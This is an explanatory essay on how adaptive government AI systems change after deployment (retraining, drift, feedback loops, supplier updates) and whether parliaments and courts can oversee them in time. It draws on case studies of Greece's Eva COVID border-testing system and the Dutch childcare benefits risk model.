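# Can democratic oversight keep pace with government AI that learns and adapts?

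## How government AI changes in use, and who oversees it

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to choose which tax returns to audit, which benefit claims to investigate and which faces in a crowd to compare with a police watchlist. Most of these systems use a model, a statistical formula that software fits to records of past cases. The model gives each new case a score, and the agency acts on scores above a set threshold. Parliaments oversee the agencies by passing the laws that govern them, controlling their budgets and questioning their officials, and courts oversee them by striking down unlawful decisions.

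Much of that oversight developed around things that stay fixed, such as a written rule or a decision in one person's file. AI systems are often adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes after deployment, whether they update themselves or people update them. A minister can approve one version in January, and by summer the agency may be running another that treats some people differently. Whether democratic oversight can cope depends a good deal on the kind of change and on who hears about it.

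### Four kinds of change, and drift

In online learning, a system continuously updates its model from the results of its own use. A tax office might feed each day's audit results into the model overnight, so the next morning's scores differ slightly. Nobody plans a new version, and overseers have no obvious date on which to ask to see one. Periodic retraining is more deliberate, with staff retraining the model on newer data, perhaps every quarter, and then starting to use the new version.

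*Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector* (Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández, 2024) calls systems that can adjust their own parameters "self-learning" and warns that they make an agency more likely to apply different standards within the same process. One of its cases is Aidan, the US Department of Education's chatbot for questions about student aid. Aidan keeps records of users' conversations to improve later answers, and staff do not read most answers before users receive them. Errors in the records can cause errors in many later answers.

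Changing the threshold an agency applies to a model's scores can have a large effect on people, even though the model stays the same. British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, leaving the software unchanged. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month.

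Some changes happen outside the agency, when a supplier replaces the model it provides. Public bodies increasingly build on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) identifies this reliance on outsiders as a threat to accountability. The agency's software requests a model by name, and the supplier decides which model that name refers to. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) followed one such name, "deepseek-chat" from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed those releases publicly. Suppliers can also change the filters, standing instructions or routing around a model, and they document changes to existing services much less consistently than launches.

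Five of the nine suppliers in the same study document a way for customers to keep using a fixed version. But none of the nine lets outsiders verify that the version in service is the one covered by the supplier's published safety tests. Such a check seems technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts other firms' models, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can later check that the version hasn't changed.

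Drift is a change in the world or the data that makes a model less accurate or makes it behave differently, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, if working patterns shift after a recession, a formula fitted to older benefit claims could begin to flag honest people whose irregular hours used to be rare. Drift is also the main reason to update a model. *Update Opacity* (2026) starts from the need to update deployed models regularly to stop them deteriorating, and its title refers to users' resulting inability to say why a new version treats the same case differently. If an agency instead freezes a model in its approved form, the model may get worse, and the agency may not notice. In a public-sector project described in *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), the teams had no system for receiving dated versions of their data, so they worked from static copies and had trouble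 detecting drift.

Testers can tell drift from the other changes by running an old case through the system again. If only the world has changed, the case gets the same score as before. If somebody has moved the threshold, the score is also the same, but the agency may act on it differently. If the model has learned online, been retrained or been replaced by its supplier, the score can differ. Testers have to run the case many times with generative models, which produce text rather than a score. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, that the same input can yield different outputs without any update.

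### Feedback loops

A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Feedback loops arise easily in government because an agency usually finds out the truth only about the cases it inspects. If an agency uses a model's output to send inspectors to one district, the new training data will include the violations they find there but omit those they would have found elsewhere.

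Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the consequences for police patrols. Their simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the software picks a district at random, with odds in proportion to the crimes on record there. If the officer sees a crime, it goes into the record, while the other district adds nothing that day. Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A split in proportion to crime would give B 11/21 of the visits, or about 52%. But once the visits stand at that split, B's share of the new records is

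(11/21 × 0.11) ÷ (11/21 × 0.11 + 10/21 × 0.10) ≈ 55%

because B receives more visits and each visit finds slightly more. The new records raise B's share of visits, which raises its share of records again. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of the patrols tends to 100%. If the two districts have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the records with which the system began, and the software never learns that the districts are alike.

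Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because those reports come in regardless of where the officer is. By the paper's formula, A ends up with about 46% of the patrols, close to its proper 48%, if reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight in the data, but only about 38% if discovered crimes carry nine tenths of the weight. The model is deliberately simple, and a real police force has many officers and other sources of information, but the results roughly indicate that the loop is more worrying when more of the data comes from discovered crimes. Benefit fraud is probably one of the worse cases, because much of it is found only when somebody investigates.

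De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and treat the loop as normal for machine learning in public bodies. One of their examples is a Mexican social-services system whose interventions change the households it later scores. They argue that much drift comes from the system's own use, so an agency cannot attribute it only to outside changes. Routine performance figures may not reveal this. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes an agency whose model keeps improving on test data while its earlier recommendations determine whom the agency investigates, and therefore which outcomes enter the data.

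### What parliaments and courts can do

Parliaments can set rules in law, including what an agency may use a model for and what it must publish. They can refuse funding or attach conditions to it. Members question ministers, committees hold inquiries and call witnesses, and audit offices examine how agencies spend and perform. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) sets out the American versions of these tools, from subpoenas and annual budget hearings to the work of the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress. The office typically revises its list of high-risk programmes every two years.

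Courts oversee government AI mainly through judicial review, which examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A judge may quash a decision and send it back to the agency, but will not normally remake it, for example by picking a better threshold. A court also cannot act until someone brings a claim, and it then reviews past conduct. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled on two pilots in which South Wales Police had scanned faces in public. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), the court found that a legal framework for the technology existed, but that the force had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law.

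The force began its trials in 2017, three years before that ruling, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. The litigation settled some questions of principle but left police to choose the threshold. After the ruling, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advised forces to set it "with care", but no law specifies a value. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that some live systems ran at 0.6 in 2026, although the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, recommends 0.64.

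Political scientists classify these activities by what triggers them. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators check a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. The annual budget hearing is a patrol. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of a fire alarm from 2014, when news reports and an inspector general revealed long waits for care at US veterans' hospitals, and deaths among those waiting. Congress then investigated and passed legislation. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also list the right to challenge an agency in court as a fire alarm, and describe patrols as direct but costly.

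Alarms take less work for the legislature, but one weakness, which Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, is that the people who sound them come, by definition, from groups that the agency's decisions affect. With an adaptive system, those people also may not know that anything has changed. A veteran waiting for an appointment knows about the delay, but a claimant whom the new version flags, and whom the old version would have let through, sees only an investigation. She cannot compare the two versions or see the other cases that would reveal a pattern. Patrols do not depend on complaints, but an annual hearing may cover only one of several versions.

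### What it means to keep pace

Oversight needs to keep pace only with material changes, which are updates large enough to alter outcomes, reasons or affected groups and therefore need fresh scrutiny. Let M be the usual time between material changes, D the time it takes somebody to detect a fault, U the time to understand it and C the time to correct it. Oversight keeps pace when D + U + C is no longer than M, because the correction then arrives while the faulty version is still in use. Dividing D + U + C by M gives the number of versions by which oversight lags.

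Suppose an agency retrains a model every 90 days, each retraining is material, and a court takes 540 days from claim to judgment. If a claim starts the day a version enters service, the court will rule on a version that is six retrainings old. If the claimant first needed 180 days to discover the fault, the lag grows to eight retrainings. If only one retraining in four is material, the interval between material changes (M) is 360 days, and the 540-day case lags by one and a half material changes.

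The actual time between changes varies widely. DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months, or roughly one every two months, although some may not be material to a given agency. The change to the British police threshold lasted about a month, and the public learned of it more than a year later. A model updated every 90 days would go through about twelve versions in the three years between the first trials in south Wales and the appeal ruling.

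A late judgment can still be useful. Courts can quash old decisions or award compensation even if the agency has since changed its model, and a fault that survives every retraining, such as an unlawful variable that nobody removes, can still be corrected six versions later. The definition covers only whether overseers can stop a fault while it is still doing harm. It applies to all the overseers together, so an internal auditor who finds the fault in a week and has the power to suspend the model can make up for a slow court.

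### The pessimistic argument

Some writers think oversight inherently lags behind government AI. Raieste (2026), in *What AI and cyberocracy mean for democratic government*, argues that data and AI let a government act faster, while the procedures that hold it to account do not speed up. Raieste, who heads the public-sector business of the technology company Nortal, recommends better system design to fix this. In the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy adds that AI gives the executive knowledge and analytical power that parliaments and courts lack. Neither writer compares the timing of an actual inquiry or lawsuit with that of an actual AI update, so their case rests on general reasoning.

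Put as an argument, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Overseers judge a system against fixed standards.
2. Adaptive systems move between one judgment and the next.
3. Overseers know less about a system than its operators do.

Overseers will regularly judge a system that is no longer in use, and will not know whether their findings apply to its successor.

The premise about fixed standards is weaker than it looks. A duty not to discriminate applies to the seventh version of a system as much as to the first, and American law has required congressional committees since 1946 to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over agencies. The evidence, such as a dated test report or the record before a court, is more often what stays fixed. The premise that the systems change is plainly true, but it supports the conclusion only if the versions differ in the respect that matters. Retraining a system six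 times on the same skewed records may well reproduce the same fault each time, whereas changing a threshold can create or remove a fault within hours.

The claim about knowledge has the best support. Huang and colleagues expect self-learning to widen the existing information gap between those who run complex systems and those who have to assess them. Outside testing could narrow the gap, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine suppliers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. The operators may lack information too. An agency that keeps no dated versions of its data, or cannot verify which model its supplier is running, can tell a parliamentary committee little even when it wants to cooperate.

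There are three broad answers, each addressing a different part of the argument. First, a government can require a person to approve each new version before it enters service. That lengthens M and gives overseers time to catch up, but it also increases exposure to drift. The safeguard is weak if approval becomes a formality, which can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

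Overseers can instead set limits on change in advance. They might require the rate of false positives, cases that the model flags wrongly, to stay below a stated level for every group, and let the agency update the model as often as it likes within that limit. Overseers then judge the limit, which stays the same when the model changes. How well this works depends largely on whether they can predict which measurements will matter.

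Or the government can monitor the system continuously to shorten D. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found wide agreement that monitoring after deployment is necessary but very little agreement on how to do it. Drift is still hard to detect, it is unclear how often to check for it, and human reviewers struggle to keep up when an organisation expands a system quickly. Monitoring inside an agency also does little to help a parliament oversee the system if the agency doesn't share the results. Police chiefs had the findings about their face-search software in September 2024, but the Home Office didn't publicly confirm the bias until more than a year later. William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded that meaningful oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research".

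## Greece's border testing system, which relearned every day

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 but could test only about one in six of them for COVID-19. A system called Eva chose which ones to test. It is a clear case of online learning in government, because it recalculated the risk of each group of travellers every day from the latest test results. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos, Vishal Gupta and colleagues built Eva and reported its results in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2021. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones.

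Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain the design in a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. In August and September 2020 the system handled travellers from about 42,000 households a day, and medical teams at 40 ports of entry carried out about 5,400 tests a day. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive, so Greece had to make better use of the tests it had.

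### From arrival form to infection rate

At least 24 hours before arrival, each household filled in a form with its country and region of origin, age groups, genders, port of entry and destination in Greece. Eva sorted travellers into types and treated everyone within a type as equally likely to carry the virus. Each country began as one type. A statistical method that keeps only the strongest predictors then checked whether any region, age group or gender had test results far from those expected based on country alone. If Madrid stood out, the software replaced "Spain" with "Spain, Madrid" and "Spain, not Madrid". Over the whole summer, this step picked out a handful of regions but no age groups or genders.

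Estimating each type's infection rate was hard because only about 2 travellers in 1,000 carried the virus and some countries sent few visitors. One positive among 50 tests gives an estimated rate of 2%, ten times the typical rate, but could be due to chance. Bastani and colleagues calculated that using the raw share of positive tests was, on average, less accurate than assuming nobody carried the virus. They instead used Bayesian updating, which starts from a provisional estimate and adjusts it as results arrive.

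The provisional estimate takes the form of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible infection rate is. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and each update adds the positive tests to a and the negative tests to b. Suppose a type starts at Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. If 100 of its travellers take tests and 4 are positive, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 195), with a mean of 5/200, or 2.5%. A weighted average gives the same answer:

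new estimate = S/(S + n) × starting mean + n/(S + n) × share of tests positive

Here n is the number of tests, and S, the starting value of a + b, is how many tests the starting estimate counts for. Both are 100 in the example, so the new estimate is halfway between 1% and 4%. If only 10 travellers had taken tests and one was positive, the raw share would be 10%, but the estimate would be only 1.8%.

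Eva calculated the starting mean and S from the combined results for all types, so its estimate for a country with few tests stayed close to the typical rate. It used only the last two weeks of results because older tests reveal little about a current outbreak. The team chose that window after talking to epidemiologists.

The team also tried a more complex method, gradient boosting, on about 67,000 records. When the team added one invented positive case from one country, the estimate for a second country fell by 81% and the estimate for a third rose by 504%. The second country's estimate had been above 3%, high enough for officials to consider changing its entry rules. Under the Bayesian method, an extra case in one country has almost no effect on the others when there are many types. This kept update opacity low, because the epidemiologists watching the estimates could usually connect a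 change to the results behind it.

### Choosing whom to test

Sending every test to the types with the highest estimated rates is called exploitation. Within days, it would have left Eva with no recent results for the other types, creating a feedback loop in which a new outbreak among them could go unnoticed. Eva therefore used some tests for exploration, testing travellers from places that seemed low-risk but whose true rate was uncertain. For example, two types might both have an estimated rate of 1%, one at Beta(1, 99) and the other, after far more tests, at Beta(10, 990). The chance that the true rate exceeds 2% is about 14% for the less-tested type and about 0.5% for the other, so testing the less-tested type is more likely to change what officials believe.

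The software ranked types by an "optimistic Gittins index", a score that combines the chance of finding an infection today with the value of better estimates later. It looked only one day ahead, since exploratory results soon went out of date. Some of the team's Greek partners at first thought exploratory tests were wasteful. Bastani and colleagues used charts of the uncertainty around each estimate to show them that an apparently safe type might have a high infection rate.

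Laboratories needed 24 to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to choose all of a day's tests in advance because some remote ports lacked reliable internet. Without a correction, it would have kept exploring an uncertain type until the first results came back, even if the tests already under way would provide enough information. Eva therefore counted each pending test at its expected result. For a type at Beta(1, 99), that is 0.01 of a positive and 0.99 of a negative, so 100 pending tests give Beta(2, 198). The mean stays at 1%, but the standard deviation falls from about 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points, which makes further exploration less valuable. If the laboratory then reports four positives, the real results replace the expected ones and the estimate becomes the 2.5% worked out above.

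The correction made a large difference when Bastani and colleagues reran the allocation for 1 September. Without it, the software would have tested more than half the travellers of a type with 0.54 cases per 1,000, but only about 30% of a type with 2.89. With it, the software tested nearly all of the riskier type and very few of the other.

Eva assigned one test to the traveller type with the highest score, recalculated that score, and repeated the process until the tests or the travellers ran out. Each port had its own daily limit. If travellers of the chosen type were due at several ports, Eva used a test from the port with the most tests left, which saved tests at small ports for rarer types. The results went into the database within two days, and the next estimates included them.

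### How many infected travellers it found

In the peak season of August and September, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. Afterwards the figure fell to 1.36. The team also compared Eva with three rules that test people in proportion to their country's published cases per head, deaths per head or share of tests that were positive. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards.

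Nobody ran the alternatives at the border, so these comparisons are calculations of what would have happened. Suppose 10,000 people arrive from each of two countries and there are 5,000 tests. Eva allocates 4,500 tests to the first country, which find 90 infections (2%), and 500 to the second, which find one (0.2%). Random testing would split the tests evenly and find about 50 infections in the first group and 5 in the second. Eva's total of 91 is about 1.65 times the 55 found by random testing. The calculation needs an infection rate for the second country, and that rate comes from exploratory tests of low-risk travelers, so those tests also made it possible to judge the system.

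Published figures were a weaker guide partly because they were late. Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* reports that infections typically rose nine days before public data showed the increase. The rules would have needed much the same data systems as Eva, so Bastani and colleagues attribute Eva's advantage over the rules to learning from recent tests.

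The team was evaluating its own system, and for privacy reasons its charts show ratios instead of the actual numbers of infections. According to Exemplars in Global Health, Eva found about 40% of infected travellers who had no symptoms, which suggests that the border tests missed more than half of them. None of these figures measures how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece.

### Who set the goal and who could change it

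Nikos Hardalias, the deputy minister for civil protection, gave parliament the government's account in a December 2020 speech, printed in Civil Protection Greece's *Νίκος Χαρδαλιάς στη Βουλή προς την αντιπολίτευση για τον Αλγόριθμο ΕΥΑ* (2020). He said the government's experts had planned to test a random 10–15% of arrivals. At the end of April, Drakopoulos emailed the prime minister to offer help, and after a half-hour conversation the prime minister referred him to the government's epidemiologists. On 1 May the team proposed targeted testing to find as many infected travellers as possible and to estimate each country's risk early.

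The scientists proposed the goal, and the executive adopted it and set the limits. The public health secretariat decided how many tests each port received. Political leaders chose a cautious approach, which Hardalias said put public health ahead of the convenience of travellers from important tourist markets.

Approval came on 15 June, on condition that the epidemiologists continuously monitored the tests and results. If Eva ever did worse than random testing, officials could switch back within a day. Officials could hardly have approved each day's list, because the software had to produce it between midnight and 12:01 a.m.

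Eva changed in a larger way during the season. At first, before the ports had produced enough results, a neural network scored countries from their published figures, and the software allocated tests in proportion to the scores. The version that Bastani and colleagues describe entered service on 6 August, more than seven weeks after the June approval, the only approval Hardalias mentioned. Switching from published figures to border results changes which groups face tests, so it would count as a material change.

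Lawyers and privacy experts helped the team decide what to leave out of the form. Travellers didn't have to give their occupation, for example, and Bastani told Exemplars in Global Health that the team was surprised by how little information it needed. She also told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the designers saw only grouped counts, such as 17 men in their thirties from one country with one positive test, and never names or identity numbers. These limits protected privacy, but Eva still treated people differently by where they came from, which was the purpose of the types.

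Officials saw the estimates and test allocations on a dashboard, and made the decisions with wider consequences themselves, such as requiring a negative test before travel from a particular country. Hardalias said this requirement cut arrivals from the affected country by 30–40%. According to Penn LDI, officials weighed Eva's estimates alongside their own considerations when they tightened the rules.

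### What parliament and the courts could review

Hardalias and the University of Southern California, where Drakopoulos and Gupta worked, described Eva publicly in late July, but parliament questioned the minister only after the season. The Hellenic Informatics Union's *SARS-CoV-2* (2020) put ten questions to ministries on 9 November, two days after Greece returned to lockdown. On 20 November Giorgos Tsipras of Syriza, an opposition party, raised the union's criticisms in the Hellenic Parliament's *Ερωτήματα σχετικά με τον αλγόριθμο EVA που χρησιμοποιήθηκε στο άνοιγμα της χώρας* (2020). He objected that the government had adopted Eva without a published technical description, a test it had to pass or a competition with other proposals. Two days later, in the Hellenic Parliament's *Εγκληματικά πρόχειρος ο αλγόριθμος ελέγχων Κορωνοϊού στις πύλες εισόδου* (2020), Kriton Arsenis of MeRA25 asked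 which agency had taken delivery of the software and who had signed its evaluations.

Hardalias answered both on 7 December, more than five weeks after Eva stopped. He named the scientists, pointed to the public code on GitHub and said that epidemiologists had assessed the method daily before launch, but he gave no score it had to reach. He said that no other team had submitted a proposal and that this one had worked unpaid. He also accused his critics of calling whatever they didn't understand magic and wanting to burn it. He said that 7,500 targeted tests had achieved as much as 15,000 to 22,500 random ones. At the later peak-season average of 1.85, they would equal about 13,900. Parliament couldn't check his figure against a published evaluation, because the *Nature* paper didn't appear until 22 September 2021, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine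 learning* (2021).

A court would have had a fixed decision to review, the one of 28 June that imposed sample testing and temporary restrictions on arrivals. An earlier parliamentary question about faults in the arrival form, the Hellenic Parliament's *Δυσλειτουργίες και προβλήματα στο σύστημα συμπλήρωσης υποχρεωτικής ηλεκτρονικής φόρμας* (2020), identifies this decision. Judges could in principle have examined whether ministers had the power to make it, whether the form collected too much data and whether selection by origin was proportionate. To review one traveller's selection, they would also have needed that day's estimates and list of tests, since the same code gave different results on different days. Another question would have been what legal limits apply to algorithms that revise themselves, an issue French and European courts have addressed.

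### Whether fast learning was governable

Eva's defenders can point out that the epidemiologists didn't need to judge each of its daily versions. The goal stayed the same, they could compare Eva's results with those of random testing, and test results came back within two days. At an infection rate of 0.2%, 5,400 daily tests would find about 11 cases if assigned at random and about 20 if assigned by Eva. If Eva had lost its advantage, the drop in cases found would probably have shown within several days, and switching back to random testing would have taken one more day. Overseers could have corrected that kind of failure well within a mission of about three months.

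The short mission also gave the government a natural point to stop. By October infection was so widespread that countries differed less in risk, which made targeting less useful. The designers themselves recommended compulsory tests before travel. But Hardalias said Greece would use the same system in 2021 if tests were still scarce.

Critics can reply that these checks all took place inside the executive and measured only the goal it had chosen. The number of infections found doesn't show whether the government should have opened the borders or chosen this team. The five epidemiologists Hardalias named as the government's scientific group also co-wrote the companion paper. Their involvement gave them the knowledge to monitor Eva but made them less independent. The short mission was a disadvantage for parliament because the system had stopped before members asked how the government had chosen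 it.

Fast results let people who already had access to the data oversee Eva's performance, but they did little to help parliament, which had no published evaluation or regular reports while Eva was running. Nothing in the method would have prevented the government from publishing the daily allocations by country and the comparison with random testing during the season.

### Welfare and policing

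A welfare agency would find the same design much harder to run. If a fraud investigation takes six months, a system that updates daily makes about 180 rounds of choices before the first result comes back, whereas Eva made one or two. That result would also be too old for Eva's two-week window. The agency could use older data, but it would then be slower to notice change. It could also enter expected results for pending investigations, but with a six-month wait it would be relying largely on the model's own predictions.

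The result may also be less reliable than a laboratory test. A laboratory tests a swab the same way whatever the reason for choosing the traveller, but an investigator who knows that software flagged a claimant may look harder for mistakes. In policing, an unreported crime may never enter the data, and a patrol that finds nothing may have missed a crime.

Exploration would help with part of this, because an agency that checks some cases at random learns about people its model would not select. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), on audits by the US Internal Revenue Service, finds that even a little random selection greatly reduces bias in estimates of how many people underpay. But the estimates are still not guaranteed to be unbiased, which the paper considers unacceptable for many public policies, and random audits burden people who have paid correctly. In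 Greece the burden was relatively small, since a healthy traveller whom Eva picked gave a swab and usually had the result within two days. But an honest claimant picked at random for a fraud investigation could wait months to be cleared.

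## The Dutch childcare benefits model and parliament's late response

The Netherlands ran a welfare model with many of these problems for more than six years. From April 2013, Toeslagen, the benefits office then within the tax service, used it to score applications for childcare and rent benefits and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model was part of a scandal in which the tax service falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parliament's lower house didn't obtain the documents about the model until November 2021, two years after the model last ran.

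### How the model chose and learned

Childcare benefit covers up to 96% of a poorer family's childcare costs. The office pays it in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a mistake in the application can leave the family in debt. The model was supposed to help staff find mistakes early. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the House dated 26 November from Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, describes the model. Once a month it gave every draft decision a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Reviewers took as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had staff to handle, so the threshold for review in effect moved with staffing.

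The model compared each application with past ones that staff had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare, its inputs included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included citizenship partly because of a 2013 fraud in which a gang claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications.

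Toeslagen trained the first version on applications that staff had already reviewed, including some from a register of fraud signals. Staff then regularly added newly reviewed cases and retrained the model, recalculating the weight of each input. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight of the resulting scorecards, which list the points for each answer, and discusses them in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The scorecards date from March 2016 to April 2019 and are three to nine months apart. Toeslagen called the model self-learning, although people supplied the examples and chose which inputs it could use.

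The model itself had selected many of the new examples, which created a feedback loop. In Ensign and colleagues' model of police patrols, a visit that finds no crime adds nothing to the record. Dutch reviewers, by contrast, also recorded the applications they found correct, and staff added some random cases. As correct applications from foreigners accumulated, nationality lost its predictive value. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

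The reviewers' decisions were not always reliable. If a parent didn't send documents, or the office failed to record them properly, a reviewer could wrongly cut the benefit. The office's own figures, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, suggest this risk was large. The office received no documents in response to 7,946 of the 18,306 letters asking selected childcare applicants for evidence. About two thirds of the decisions to stop childcare benefit followed a letter without a reminder. A model trained on such outcomes may partly learn to recognise people who don't answer letters, some of whom are entitled to the money.

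Selection delayed the first payment on a new application by a month, sometimes several. Families already receiving the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Reviewers made the final decision without knowing the score or the reason for the selection. This may have limited automation bias, since they had no score to defer to, but it also prevented them from telling parents what looked wrong or noticing misleading inputs. They stopped the benefit in 39% of childcare cases, reduced it in 24%, raised it in 7% and left it unchanged in 30%. The unchanged cases were false positives even by the office's own strict standards.

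### The model's share of the harm

The model affected a family's risk by influencing the chance that the office would check its application, but the law and the officials who applied it largely determined how much the family would lose if the check found a problem.

Poor, single and foreign applicants faced more checks. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government sent to the House in April 2022, 21% of the people selected for childcare checks did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. Their average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since low earners receive the largest benefits and so can run up the largest debts. The office could not reconstruct how much each input contributed.

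Removing nationality seems to have changed little. In one month of 2019, after the childcare model had stopped using it, about 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants lacked Dutch nationality, against 4.5% of the others. Other inputs can carry similar information, such as the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which the office also used to determine how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was 2 years among selected childcare applicants and 28 years among all recipients.

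The large debts came mainly from officials applying the law strictly. Van Huffelen explained in a second letter, dated 8 December (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), that until October 2019 officials could cancel a family's entire childcare benefit for failing to pay a small part of its own contribution. The average yearly benefit among selected childcare cases was €9,971. A family that left €200 of its contribution unpaid could therefore owe nearly €10,000, whereas under a proportionate rule it might have owed a few hundred. Amnesty International adds that officials automatically attributed intent or gross negligence to parents they had labelled as fraudsters if the debt exceeded €3,000. Those parents could not repay in instalments.

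The benefits office later examined whether its staff had treated people more harshly after the model selected them. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Staff had telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others, and the study found no sign of harsher treatment. The office's own employees read the files for the study, but two outside professors validated the method and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, so the finding is more convincing for childcare benefit.

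About 5,400 (7%) of the 80,000 people the model selected between 2014 and 2019 are recognised victims of the scandal. Most of the 80,000 were rent-benefit applicants, and among those selected for childcare checks the share is 22%. By mid-2021 some 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so most victims probably came to the office's attention in other ways. For example, one team looked for organised fraud at childcare providers and then had staff check the parents who used them. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but they would have been just as ruinous. Under a milder law, many people wrongly selected would have faced only a delay, although some groups would still have been delayed more often than others.

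### Who knew what, and when

The first outsiders to notice a pattern dealt with many parents at once. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax service was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit. Most of the other dates come from the regulator's report, van Huffelen's letters and an official chronology, *Tijdlijn contacten met AP rondom (tweede) nationaliteit*.

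| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Parliament | The government mentions the model among its measures against benefit fraud |
| 2013 | Deputy ombudsman | Questions the nationality input, then accepts that it was not designed to discriminate but warns that it could do so in practice |
| July 2017 | Data protection authority | Asks about nationality and receives a wrong answer from the tax service |
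| August 2017 | National ombudsman | Criticises the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families |
| October 2018 | Toeslagen | Drops nationality from the childcare model |
| May 2019 | Tax service | Corrects its 2017 answer to the regulator |
| November 2019 | Toeslagen | Runs the model for the last time and profiles its 1,000 highest scores for an advisory committee |
| July 2020 | Parliament and regulator | The House receives a technical briefing on risk models; the regulator finds the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory; Toeslagen formally ends the model |
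| November 2021 | Parliament | Receives more than 70 documents about the model |
| April 2022 | Parliament | Learns that staff had also used the scores for other purposes |

Oversight took 87 months in all, from April 2013 to July 2020. The regulator received its first tip in April 2017, so detection (D) took 48 months and understanding (U) took 39. Correction (C) then took almost no time. If new scorecards appeared about every five months, oversight lagged by roughly 16 versions. But the deputy ombudsman had asked about nationality in the first year, so the delay came more from the failure to follow up on an early warning than from the lack of one.

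The childcare model had stopped using nationality 21 months before the regulator ruled. The regulator still fined the tax service €2.7 million in December 2021 over its handling of nationality, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). It fined the service another €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist, described in the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

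Oversight didn't directly stop the monthly runs either. Toeslagen ended them in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Staff kept using the last set of scores for about eight months after that, until July 2020, to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies.

### Why questions to the government failed

The government named the model in 2013, so the House could have asked about it from then on, but the name revealed little about how it worked. In July 2017 the tax service wrongly told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. It sent a correction almost 22 months later, after the authority had inspected its offices.

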